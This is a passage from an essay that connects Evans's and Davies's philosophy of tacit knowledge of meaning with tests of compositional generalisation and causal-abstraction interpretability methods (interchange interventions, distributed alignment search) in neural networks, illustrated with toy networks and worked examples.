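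This is strong evidence that the transformer did not apply the two rules in the general way that compositional generalisation requires. We don't know whether people would do better, since nobody has tested them on these chains, and they made mistakes on about a fifth of the original commands. The transformer is tiny by current standards. Willkomm and colleagues think larger models may have a similar problem, but their experiments don't test this.

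### Could behaviour ever be enough?

Willkomm and colleagues hold that even complete success in tests like these could not establish that a network uses rules, because a network might behave exactly as a grammar predicts without containing anything that corresponds to the grammar. They therefore require grammar-level evidence. They say researchers have so far found only circuits for individual tasks, such as the one that Tang and colleagues traced in a small transformer.

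Goodale and Mascarenhas are clearly right in one respect. They imagine a language with just four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. The simplest way to handle it is probably to list all four. As with Evans's hundred sentences, a speaker who uses the list will agree with one who composes, and there is no fifth sentence that could tell them apart.

Testing many learners can provide evidence that testing one can't. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that if every speaker of the small language knows all four sentences, the idea that each has learned a list doesn't explain why nobody knows only three. One could teach three of the sentences to many learners and see how many understand the fourth. This would still be behavioural evidence, and it would show how they learned the language but not necessarily how they use it afterwards.

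Behaviour can support the claim that a network uses rules. Willkomm and colleagues treat failure on their tests as evidence against rule use, and if failing a test makes a hypothesis less probable, passing it must make the hypothesis more probable. Suppose we initially think a network is equally likely to use general rules or a patchwork of partial regularities, and that a network with general rules would pass a certain test 95% of the time, while one with a patchwork would pass 20% of the time. A pass would raise the probability of general rules from 50% to about 83%, and a failure would lower it to about 6%.

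Passing another test adds less evidence if it resembles the earlier ones, because a patchwork network, with a separate piece for each kind of command, would probably pass them all. Varying length, rule forms and nesting is therefore more useful than trying another thousand commands of the same kind. A network that passed all of these varied tests could still be a patchwork, but the patchwork would have to become larger and more elaborate with every new kind of test. Evidence from inside the network could then be decisive, because removing one piece of a patchwork should damage only one kind of command.

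We already accept this kind of reasoning about people. Nobody has recovered a complete grammar from a speaker's brain, and the evidence that people combine the meanings of words comes mostly from what they say and understand. Even if researchers recovered a grammar from a network, they would still have to check that it matches the network's answers, and they could only do so for a finite number of commands.

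### When is a combination new?

These tests work only if the tester knows what the network was trained on. That is easy for a small network trained on artificial languages, but a large language model learns from a vast amount of text that its developer often doesn't publish. Millière writes that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned general principles or memorised a large inventory of constructions. He likens training on artificial datasets to experiments in which researchers control what an animal encounters as it grows up.

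In the hedgehog test, a model pretrained on much of the web has probably been trained on many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, even if the COGS training data contains it only as a subject. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, replaced the key words with letter strings that did not occur in the pretraining text, or with new embeddings. Both changes lowered the scores of T5, a language model from Google. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* also reports a sharp drop for pretrained models, but none for networks without pretraining. These drops may exaggerate how much the earlier exposure had helped, because a pretrained model may handle strange strings poorly wherever they occur.

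Replacing words with invented ones also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced "dog" with "ozf" and "pet" with "ygj" in a test of whether models can tell what follows from a sentence. The main results held up, which suggests that they didn't depend on the models having seen those particular words. But "A man catches his ozf" still has a familiar structure, and Lake and Baroni's network did best at putting new words into familiar structures.

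Earlier exposure to the answers cannot fully explain why pretrained models succeed. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, pretrained models only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, before training them on SCAN and COGS. These models did significantly better on the withheld English combinations than models trained from scratch, although they almost certainly had not seen those combinations before. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

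Exposure to the test combinations during training can make a model look better at composition than it is, but it cannot explain why the model fails. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that pretraining may have included some of the supposedly new combinations. Its pretrained models still did much worse on the full set of them than on a random selection of test items.

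A tester can easily find a sentence that a model has almost certainly never seen. A sentence frame with ten slots and a thousand possible words for each produces 10³⁰ sentences, so one chosen at random is very unlikely to be in a training text of even a hundred trillion words. But any two slots allow only a million pairs of words, and the training text may contain most of those. If the right answer depends only on how the words behave in pairs, a model could find it without combining all ten. To rule this out, the tester needs to know which smaller combinations the model has seen, as well as which whole sentences.

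Peng, Uselis and colleagues tried to measure this for CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*. With artificial data, they could control which pairings, such as an object with a colour, appeared in training, and accuracy fell steadily as more of the test pairings were new. For three real benchmarks, they had to estimate what the models had seen, using COCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, as a stand-in for the training data.

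## Davies's criterion: one internal cause for each shared part of meaning

Evans wanted to know what causes a speaker to understand new combinations correctly, but tests on new combinations show only which answers a system gets right. His answer relied on the loose notion of a single state behind each word. Martin Davies made this notion more precise in a 1987 paper about the same hundred-sentence language, by comparing the derivations in a theory of meaning with the causes of a speaker's understanding.

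### Matching causes to derivations

On Davies's account, a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the pattern of causes in her matches the pattern of derivations in the theory. When the derivations of several sentences' meanings share an axiom, a single state or process in the speaker, called a causal common factor, must help to cause her understanding of all those sentences. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, puts the account in terms of beliefs. Each proposition in the theory needs its own element in the person that takes her from one explicit belief to another. In Evans's language, for example, she goes from the belief that someone has said "Fa" to the belief that what they said is true if and only if John is bald.

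"Fa" says that John is bald, and "Fb" says that Harry is. In the structured theory both derivations use the axiom for "F", so a speaker who tacitly knows that theory must have a state that helps to cause her understanding of both sentences. In the list theory each sentence has its own axiom. A speaker whose understanding of both sentences depends on a shared state for "F" therefore doesn't tacitly know the list theory, even though it gives the right meaning for every sentence she understands.

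The structured theory comes in a version with 20 axioms and a version with 21, and they differ over which sentences should share a cause:

| Sentences | List theory (100 axioms) | Structured theory (20 axioms) | Structured theory (21 axioms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fa" and "Fb" | nothing shared | state for "F" | state for "F", state for combining |
| "Fa" and "Ga" | nothing shared | state for "a" | state for "a", state for combining |
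| "Fa" and "Gb" | nothing shared | nothing shared | state for combining |

### The five per cent difference

Davies asks in his subtitle whether a 5% difference can matter. The theory with 21 axioms is 5% longer because the rule for joining a name to a predicate is a separate axiom instead of part of each predicate's axiom. As the last row of the table shows, the causal question is whether sentences that share no words, such as "Fa" and "Gb", still share a cause.

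An extra axiom can matter much more than the percentage increase suggests. A language with a thousand names and a thousand predicates would need either 2,000 or 2,001 axioms, a difference of 0.05%, but the extra axiom would be used to derive the meanings of all one million sentences.

Wright objected that the extra axiom has no corresponding disposition of its own. Davies's criterion allows for this axiom because it concerns shared causes and doesn't require a separate disposition for each axiom. A speaker could have a mechanism for combining words that operates whenever she understands a sentence.

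A speaker who lost the ability to combine words but kept what she knows about each one would be evidence of such a mechanism. Suppose that after an injury she still looks at John when she hears "a" and still picks out the bald people when she hears "F", but cannot understand "Fa" or any other sentence. The theory with 21 axioms explains this by the loss of one state. On the theory with 20, all ten predicate states would have to fail in the same way, each losing its rule for combining while keeping the rest. The loss of all hundred sentences would not be enough evidence on its own, because many kinds of damage could cause it. Her responses to single words provide the further evidence, which comes from outside the hundred sentences because looking at John isn't a way of understanding one of them.

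According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies held that the way speakers revise what they understand can distinguish the theory with 20 axioms from the one with 21. Suppose speakers begin to use the old sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John was bald. A learner hears three examples of the new usage, "Fa", "Gb" and "Hc". If she has one state for combining words and that state changes, she will take all hundred sentences to be about the past. If each predicate has its own rule for combining, the examples will change her understanding of only the thirty sentences that contain "F", "G" or "H".

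A change in all hundred sentences would support the theory with 21 axioms, although a thoughtful learner with ten separate rules might notice the trend and revise the other seven rules. A change in only thirty sentences is harder to interpret, since a learner with a single combining rule could have decided that "F" now means "was bald" and reinterpreted "G" and "H" similarly.

Mistakes could also suggest that "F" has a combining rule of its own, if damage made a speaker combine "F" with names wrongly while she combined every other predicate correctly. A rival theory with 20 axioms puts the rule into the axioms for names instead of the axioms for predicates. Both theories make the same sentences share causes, so a record of which sentences share causes cannot distinguish them, but mistakes in combining that affected only one name could.

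### A list that fails like a rule

A speaker's judgements about many sentences can share a cause that has nothing to do with meaning. All hundred judgements depend on her blood supply, for instance, but her blood supply would not count as knowledge of a rule. Davies built a case around this kind of dependence.

He imagines a speaker who has stored a hundred separate sentence meanings, as the list theory describes, in a memory with ten rows and ten columns. The row for "a" holds the meanings of the ten sentences about John, and the column for "F" holds the meanings of the ten sentences about baldness, so the cell where they cross holds the meaning of "Fa". Each cell needs two types of nutrient to stay alive, and loses what it stores if it lacks either. One type is supplied separately to each row, and the other separately to each column.

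If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker stops understanding the ten sentences that contain "a", and if the supply to the column for "F" fails, she stops understanding the ten that contain "F". Evans expected exactly these losses from a speaker with a state for each word. There are twenty supplies, matching his twenty states, and each sentence depends on two supplies, as it would on two states. If a single pump drives all the supplies, its failure would leave her understanding none of the hundred sentences, as would the loss of a state for combining words.

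Yet the speaker understands "Fa" by looking up its entry in a list, and nothing in her represents whom "a" denotes apart from the particular sentences about John. A pattern of loss can therefore fit the structured theory perfectly even if the speaker does not tacitly know that theory.

The grid weakens loss as evidence because its entries fail together, so the long odds against ten lost entries sharing a word do not apply to it. If the hundred sentences were placed in the grid at random, the chance that every row and column would line up with a word is less than one in 10¹⁴⁴, but stores are seldom arranged at random. A phrase book with one page for each person loses ten sentences when someone tears out the page about John. Any memory that keeps similar sentences together could fail in this way, so an investigator who finds that sentences fail in groups still has to ask whether the groups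 come from how the system works out meanings or only from how it stores sentences.

### The revision test

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Davies's diagnosis that the grid's causal structure is not sensitive to the information stored there. The nutrients would keep a cell alive whatever it held. If someone replaced the meaning of "Fa" with a recipe, the supplies to its row and column would preserve the recipe equally well. A state that embodies the axiom for "a" has to help determine what the ten pieces of knowledge are, as well as keep them in existence.

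This suggests testing whether a change in what the speaker takes one word to contribute produces a matching change in her understanding of every sentence containing that word. Suppose she learns that "Fa" is true if and only if Paul is bald, so "a" must denote Paul and not John. If she has a state for "a", changing it will also change her understanding of "Ga", "Ha" and the seven others without further teaching. If she has the grid, the new information alters only the cell for "Fa". The other nine cells for sentences containing "a" still concern John, and the nutrients do not update them. Heal lists this kind of correlated change alongside joint loss as evidence for tacit knowledge.

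The test needs care, because a speaker with a list might infer from the changed sentence that "a" has a new bearer and then deliberately correct the other nine entries. She would be relying on an explicit belief about the word, which differs from the insulated states that Evans had in mind. An investigator could look for changes that happen too quickly for such reasoning, or in speakers who cannot report that a name has changed its bearer.

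*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the more basic objection that there could be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision. The post does not construct one, but it is easy to do so by adding a copying device to the grid. When someone changes "John" to "Paul" in one cell, the device makes the same change in the other nine cells of that row. The speaker now passes the revision test, but she still understands each sentence by looking up a single stored entry.

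The copying device meets part of Davies's complaint about the nutrients, since it responds to what the cells contain. It has to treat "John" as a separable part of ten entries and connect that part with the name "a". So the speaker does have a causal common factor for "a", but it helps to cause her *revisions* and plays no part when she hears and understands a sentence. An investigator who could intervene inside her could distinguish her from a speaker with a single state for "a" by switching off the copying device and then changing one cell. Only one sentence would change, whereas altering a state for "a" would change all ten the next time the speaker heard them, without any copying. The objection therefore succeeds against evidence from revision observed from outside, but is weaker against evidence from an intervention made while the speaker is processing a sentence.

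Another objection in the post is that Davies may be unable to explain what makes a system informational and not merely causal, because he has not given a full account of information. A purely causal version of the test avoids some of this difficulty. Cutting off a nutrient can only remove an answer, whereas changing a state for "a" can turn an answer about John into the corresponding answer about Paul. An experimenter can observe that difference without a general theory of information.

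### A spare heart

Heal worries instead that the criterion may count too many things as tacit theories. She was writing about whether people predict what others will think and do by applying a tacit theory of psychology or by using their own minds as a model of other people's.

Heal imagines carrying a spare heart and experimenting on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. To predict the heart rate of someone who has climbed three flights of stairs, she gives the spare heart suitable inputs and sees how fast it beats. Its size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of her predictions. If one of these features changed, all the predictions that depend on it would change together and the rest would stay the same. A written theory of the heart with an axiom for each feature would produce the same pattern. Heal argues that, by Davies's criterion, she would therefore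 have a tacit theory of the heart simply because she had a heart to experiment on.

The revision test doesn't exclude this case, because the features of the spare heart determine what she predicts, whereas the nutrients never determined the sentence meanings. Heal notes some oddities, for example that it makes no sense to say she has forgotten part of her theory, but does not think they make it wrong to speak of a tacit theory.

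Her example of the heart matters a good deal if the question is whether people have a theory or only a model, but it is less troubling for compositional generalisation. The criterion ignores the form in which a system carries its information, and a system could combine word meanings correctly without containing anything like a written axiom. The example shows that meeting the criterion gives us no reason to think the system contains sentences in some inner language.

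### The three conditions of 1990

Davies (1990), in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, applied the idea to artificial neural networks, which were then much smaller and simpler than today's language models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that Davies wanted a sense of knowing a rule that falls between a weak one and a strong one. A system knows a rule in the weak sense if its behaviour conforms to the rule. It knows a rule in the strong sense if it contains an explicit statement of the rule that it retrieves and uses, as some older AI programs did.

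In Budding's example of conformity, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally to the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. Testing the network on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils could show which rule better describes its behaviour, but would not identify anything inside the network that makes the rule true of it.

Davies set three conditions for the intermediate kind of knowledge. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

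The condition of semantic description requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something, because otherwise there would be no pattern of meaning for the causes to match. The toy network meets this condition because its prompts are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and its answers name cities. Budding points out that the condition does not extend to the processing in between, so an internal state can be a causal common factor even if nobody can say what it means.

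Causal systematicity, the main condition, restates the 1987 criterion for any system that turns inputs into outputs. Several input-output pairs may share a pattern, such as depending on where the Eiffel Tower is. For Davies, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern if some mechanism "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". A network that has memorised every prompt separately does not meet this condition. Budding adds that interventions can distinguish the two cases, since changing a common factor should change the answers to all the Eiffel Tower prompts at once.

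Because the criterion includes the phrase "relative to that pattern", a claim that a system is causally systematic must specify which shared element of meaning is in question. The mixed speaker described earlier, who composes with only five of the ten names, is causally systematic relative to the sentences that contain "a" if "a" is one of those five, but not relative to the sentences that contain a memorised name.

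The remaining condition is syntactic structure. For Davies, a syntactic property is a physical property of the input that determines how the system processes it, and it has little to do with grammar. All inputs that share an element of meaning must share such a property, so that they engage the same causal common factor. In the toy network, the shared property could be a unit or a pattern of activity that is on for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and off for all other prompts.

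Evans's language meets this condition in written form because the ten sentences about baldness all contain the letter "F". Suppose that speakers replace the sentences with randomly assigned code numbers, so that "Fa" becomes 37 and "Fb" becomes 82. The meanings are as systematic as before, but nothing about the numerals 37 and 82 could lead a mechanism to treat them alike. The ten code numbers for sentences about baldness are all on a certain list, but a device could detect this only by storing the list. A listener could still translate each number back into its two letters and then apply the structured theory. But the translation would need a hundred separate entries, and only the second stage, which works on the letters, would be causally systematic.

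Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations do not meet the condition of syntactic structure, because a word's pattern of activity varies with its context.

### Separate causes need not be in separate places

None of the three conditions requires a causal common factor to have its own location in a brain or a network. Davies had considered this issue in 1989. He began with a modular theory, whose axioms are separate items, and asked what modularity would mean at other levels of description, including processing (what information a system uses and in what steps) and neurophysiology (the tissue that carries out those steps).

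A computer program can have a separate routine for each of the twenty words in Evans's language even if the disk stores each routine in fragments, mixed with fragments of the others. The program is modular at the level of processing, because changing the routine for "a" changes ten sentences and leaves ninety alone, but its storage is not, since a scratch on the disk might slightly damage several routines. By contrast, the nutrient grid's rows and columns are separated in space, but the grid has no mechanism for "a" at the level of processing. Davies placed the usual description of a neural network, in terms of units and connections, at a level between processing and neurophysiology.

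The difference between levels affects how much one can conclude from a double dissociation, in which one patient loses one ability and keeps another while a second patient shows the opposite pattern. If one speaker loses the sentences about John but keeps those about Harry, the sentences about John may just have been harder for her. If another speaker shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone is a less likely explanation, and neuropsychologists often infer that the two abilities depend on separate components. In 2010 Davies described this as an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one, and observed that work on neural networks had widened the range of possible explanations.

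In the nutrient grid, starving the row for "a" in one speaker and the row for "b" in another produces a perfect double dissociation between the two names, even though neither speaker has a separate semantic state for each name. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the program with scattered routines, a scratch that damages the routine for "a" may nearly always damage the one for "b", so an investigator might never find a double dissociation even though the program has a separate causal common factor for each name.

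## How interventions test for a compositional mechanism

Evans and Davies could only imagine most of their tests, because nobody can replace one word's meaning with another in a speaker's head mid-conversation. Researchers can make a very similar change to a neural network, and they can copy the network beforehand so that every test starts from the same state. The table matches the philosophers' tests with laboratory ones.

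| Test on a speaker | Test on a network | Result if each word has its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition: she learns the new name "j" from "Fj" alone | Train the network on "Fj" alone | It also gets the other nine sentences containing "j" right |
| Loss: an injury destroys her state for "a" | Ablate the part that seems to carry "a" | It fails on the ten sentences containing "a" and no others |
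| Revision: she learns that "a" denotes Paul | Edit the weights that link "a" to John | All ten sentences are now about Paul |
| Swapping a part: her state for "G" replaces her state for "F" as she hears "Fa" | Interchange intervention | It answers as it would for "Ga" |

The laboratory versions rule out some explanations that the original tests leave open. If a researcher freezes every weight except the embedding of "j", training can change only one list of numbers, so the network cannot have stored nine new entries. Direct weight editing also rules out the copying device that could pass Davies's revision test, because the network computes nothing between the edit and the next input, so the device cannot operate.

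Swapping a part is the intervention closest to revision, since it changes what a word contributes instead of removing it. But a swap affects only one run of the network and leaves the weights unchanged. A swap test is also harder to pass by luck than an ablation test, because many kinds of damage can make a network fail on "Fa", whereas a swap has to produce one particular answer out of a hundred.

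### Causal abstraction

One successful swap could be an accident, so researchers run many and compare the results with a stated hypothesis. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, then applies it to models that judge inferences between sentences.

Researchers begin by writing the hypothesis as a simple causal model, called the high-level model. It has variables, the possible values of each, and rules that determine each variable's value from the others. For the adding network, the model might add the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, and then add the third. A model that started with the last two numbers would give the same totals, so the two models are extensionally equivalent, like Evans's theories.

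The researcher then needs an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network's activity corresponds to each variable in the causal model. The inputs and outputs are easy to align, but the researcher has to find where the network holds the intermediate sum, if it does at all. The map also has to translate activity at that site into values of the sum. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Abstraction* by running the same input through the network and the causal model, then pairing the activity at the site with the model's value for the sum. If two inputs produce the same activity but different sums, the alignment has already failed.

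An interchange intervention tests the map with two inputs, a base that the network processes and a source that supplies the replacement activity. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 5, 6. In the high-level model, the sum of the first two numbers changes from 3 to 9, so the total becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher copies the activity at the chosen site from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also gives 12. Replacing the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12, because 1 + 11 = 12, so this pair of inputs cannot show which two numbers the network adds first. With 4, 5, 7 as the source, the predicted total is 12 if the network adds the first two numbers first and 13 if it adds the last two first.

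The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, under a given map, if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the model.

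Interchange intervention accuracy depends on which pairs of base and source inputs the researcher tries. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that if the base and source are always the same input, the score is just ordinary accuracy, since the swap replaces each activation with itself.

### Swapping a predicate in Evans's language

Suppose a network gives the right meaning for all hundred sentences. In a high-level model of the structured theory, the two words are the inputs. The name determines a person, the predicate determines a condition such as being bald, and the person and the condition together determine the sentence's meaning. To test whether some site carries the condition, a researcher would proceed as follows:

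1. Run the network on "Gb" (Harry is happy) and record the activity at the site.
2. Run it on "Fa" (John is bald), but replace the activity at the site with the recorded activity.
3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the meaning of "Ga" (John is happy).

The experiment closely follows one of Davies's definitions of tacit knowledge, as set out in *Interpreting Images*. On this definition, if the axioms that give the meanings of some sentences also give the meaning of another sentence, the states underlying a speaker's understanding of those sentences must be enough to explain her understanding of the other one. The axioms used for "Fa" and "Gb" also give the meaning of "Ga". The swap takes one state from each run and tests whether the two states are enough for "Ga".

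Any of the hundred sentences can be the base and any can be the source, so there are 10,000 pairs for the predicate. The table lists several things the site might carry and shows, for each, how the network would answer and how often its answer would match the prediction across all pairs.

| What the site carries | Answer when "Gb" supplies the swap into "Fa" | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
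| The predicate's condition | John is happy | 100% |
| Nothing that affects the answer | John is bald | 10% |
| The whole sentence's meaning | Harry is happy | 10% |
| The person named | Harry is bald | 1% |

In 1,000 of the pairs, the base and the source have the same predicate, so the swap should change nothing. In another 900, they have the same name but different predicates, as with "Fa" and "Ga", so a site that carried the whole sentence would also give the predicted answer. In the remaining 8,100, both words differ, and each pair distinguishes all four possibilities.

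The name requires a separate set of 10,000 tests. Taking the predicate from one source and the name from another gives a million combinations of a base and two sources.

The full set of pairs also tests Davies's idea of a causal common factor. Ten sentences contain "G". If the network uses the same state for "G" in all of them, the researcher should be able to take that state from any of the ten and get the same effect. If the state from "Gb" works in "Fa" but the state from "Gc" does not, the network may process "G" differently in different sentences.

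### Distributed alignment search

If the network's representations are distributed, swapping whole units may bring some of "b" along with "G". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which avoids this by swapping a direction, or a subspace, which contains several directions and all their combinations.

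Their simplest example is a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its output should be true only when both inputs are. The two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- unit 1 = 0.94*x* − 0.34*y*
- unit 2 = 0.34*x* + 0.94*y*

The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8, and it is always right. Suppose a researcher thinks unit 1 carries *x*. She takes *x* = 0, *y* = 1 as the base and *x* = 1, *y* = 1 as the source, and replaces unit 1's value in the base run with its value from the source run. Under the high-level model, the output should be "true", because both inputs would now be 1. But the units now hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

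If she first rotates the activity back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are *x* and *y*. She can then replace the coordinate for *x* and undo the rotation, which sets the two units to 0.60 and 1.28. These add up to 1.88, so the network answers "true", as predicted. The network does represent the variable, but spread across both units.

The example also shows that a high score can be misleading. Swapping unit 1 gives the wrong result for only one of the sixteen pairs of inputs, so the faulty alignment scores 94%. But swapping something that had no effect on the output would still score 75%, because the predicted answer is usually the same as the original one. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing what a site with no effect would score on the same pairs.

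In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and adjustment:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the activity from a base and a source, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Measure how far the output is from the high-level model's prediction.
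4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with other pairs.

The method changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, it also sets aside a subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns how many dimensions to assign to each variable, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

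Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The researchers looked for variables that record whether each pair matches. In the first layer, the best subspaces reached 100% accuracy, whereas a search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%. In the next layer, the subspaces reached at most 67%, perhaps because the network had already combined the two results.

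Some of this advantage could come from the search itself. The reported scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same pairs the researchers used to learn the rotation. The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which got the task right only half the time. The search gained nothing in small untrained networks, but it found subspaces that scored above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The trained networks had at most 32 units in a layer, so the search is unlikely to explain a perfect score in them, but it is a concern for large models.

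### The trap at the embedding layer

Suppose a researcher runs the predicate swap on a network's word embeddings, replacing the embedding of "F" in "Fa" with the embedding of "G" from "Gb". The rest of the network then receives exactly what it would have received if she had typed "Ga". It will therefore answer "John is happy" as long as it gets "Ga" right, even if it does so by looking up "Ga" in a table of a hundred entries. Any network that gets all hundred sentences right will pass the swap on all 10,000 pairs, so at this site the swap is only a behavioural test.

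Two imaginary networks show what a better test would need. Both have an input unit for each of the twenty words and an output unit for each of the ten people and ten properties. The list network has a hundred hidden units. Each switches on for only one sentence and turns on the outputs for that sentence's person and property. The structured network has twenty hidden units, one for each word, and each turns on a single output.

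| Test | List network | Structured network |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the input units for the predicates | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the best choice of hidden units | 10% | 100% |
| Swap the best subspace of the hidden layer | 100% | 100% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 1 sentence lost | 10 sentences lost |

Intervening on the hidden units instead of the input units reveals that the network uses a list. To answer "John is happy", the list network would normally need its unit for "Ga" to be on. That unit is off when the network processes either "Fa" or "Gb", so swapping units between those two runs cannot turn it on.

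Swapping a subspace also fails to reveal the list. Ten directions each add up the hidden units for one predicate. Swapping the values along these directions from "Gb" into "Fa" leaves the unit for "Fa" at 0.9, sets the other nine "F" units to −0.1, and sets all ten "G" units to 0.1. The total for baldness is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the total for happiness is 10 × 0.1 = 1. John's total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and Harry's is 0. The network outputs "John is happy", as the structured theory predicts, even though it has a separate unit for every sentence. This happens because the swap comes after the network has looked up "Fa" and changes only the property part of the answer.

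A successful swap shows that one can still change the predicate's contribution separately from the name's at the chosen site. It doesn't show how the network uses the two contributions afterwards, or whether it used a list earlier. A later site leaves less room for the network to use a list after it, but if the site is close to the output, the network may already have used one. The most informative sites are in between, where a network that used a list would have to represent the sentence as a whole.

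Even in a late layer, a subspace that seems to encode a relation between words can hold only the words themselves. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, a subspace seemed to record whether the first word entails the second, with 100% accuracy. The researchers then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the first word and could swap it with 97–98% accuracy. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words side by side rather than the relation between them.

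The same check on the network that compared pairs of objects gave 50–51%, which is about chance. In that network, the subspace recorded whether the first two objects matched, and the researchers could not break it down into the individual objects. The results of this check are much better evidence of how the networks process their inputs than the perfect swap score alone, which both networks achieved.

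Ablation can provide evidence that the swap does not, as the last row of the table shows. Removing one hidden unit makes the list network lose one sentence and the structured network lose ten. But the site matters here too. Removing the input unit for "F" makes either network lose all ten sentences about baldness, as would happen to a speaker who could not hear the word. The ablation therefore has to target a component that comes after word input.

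A swap would help expose Davies's nutrient grid, which passes the ablation test. The nutrient supplies stay on whichever sentence the speaker hears, so exchanging their state between two sentences would change nothing. The best evidence for shared processing would therefore be a component, beyond the word embeddings, that passes both tests. Removing it should damage the answers to the ten sentences containing "F" and no others, and replacing its activity should turn those answers into the corresponding answers about "G".

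Even this could be true of a network that copies its word codes through several layers before it looks up the sentence. So the researcher would also need to search the later layers for parts whose removal makes the network fail on only one sentence.

Weight editing can also fail to distinguish the two networks. If the researcher gives "a" the embedding of "b", all ten sentences about John become sentences about Harry, even in the list network, which now looks up Harry's entries. A more revealing edit would make "a" denote Paul, if no name in the language denotes him yet. In the structured network she could do this by redirecting the one connection that runs from the hidden unit for "a" to John, whereas in the list network she would have to redirect ten connections.

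### What it takes to implement a computation

Even complete access to a network's activity is not enough to determine which computation, if any, the network carries out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes the principle of "No Computation without Abstraction". Under this principle, a system implements a computation only if a causal model of the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation. A translation redescribes the system's states in new variables without losing information, as the 20-degree rotation does. Abstraction then groups the new variables and ignores some differences between their values, so that many patterns of activity can count as the same condition, such as being bald.

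Wright asked what it is for a system to "embody" information, and this is a precise proposal. It is also consistent with his doubt that each axiom must have its own physical state, because after a rotation the person and the condition can be separate variables even though every unit in the layer helps to represent both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also say what makes an internal state a representation. Like Davies, they start from inputs and outputs that already stand for something. They then suggest that an internal state gets its content from its causal role, which the matching variable in the high-level model describes. To represent a property in a given task, a state has to meet three conditions:

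- **Information.** The state carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can get the property wrong.

The predicate swap shows how a researcher could check these three conditions. A probe can test whether a site carries information about the predicate, and the change in the network's answer after the swap shows that the network uses that information. The swap also produces a misrepresentation, because the sentence is still "Fa" but the state at the site now stands for happiness, and the network wrongly answers that John is happy. But the input units of the list network also meet all three conditions, so a network can represent the parts of a sentence without composing its meaning from them.

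The principle states only a necessary condition, but the three philosophers are inclined to treat it as also sufficient. They test this view on an unusual circuit that compares two pairs of objects. One part of the circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part separately computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when those two parts have the same value, so a translation can recover the missing variable, and the natural algorithm then counts as an abstraction of the circuit.

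Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really follow the natural algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that researchers can still use the translation to work out how to control the circuit in terms of that algorithm, and that it is hard to see what more an explanation should provide for a single, fixed range of inputs. But if translations are unrestricted, almost any network that performs a task would implement every algorithm for that task.

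Evans's question is harder to answer on this view, because a network can implement more than one computation. The list network clearly implements the list theory. But subspaces of its hidden layer also respond to swaps as the structured theory predicts, so it seems to implement that theory too. Evidence that a network implements the structured theory would then not be evidence against its also implementing the list theory.

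When the aim is to predict how a system will handle new inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard also require the states that play the role of the variables to be "native to how the system itself works", so that a new input can put the system into the right state. They imagine a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and then sees pairs of arrows. If the child has a state for sameness in general, two matching arrows should produce it, and the rest of the algorithm can proceed as before. The list network has no comparable states for predicates. Adding an eleventh predicate to it would take ten new hidden units, one for each name, while the structured network would need only one.

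## Evidence from networks trained on controlled tasks

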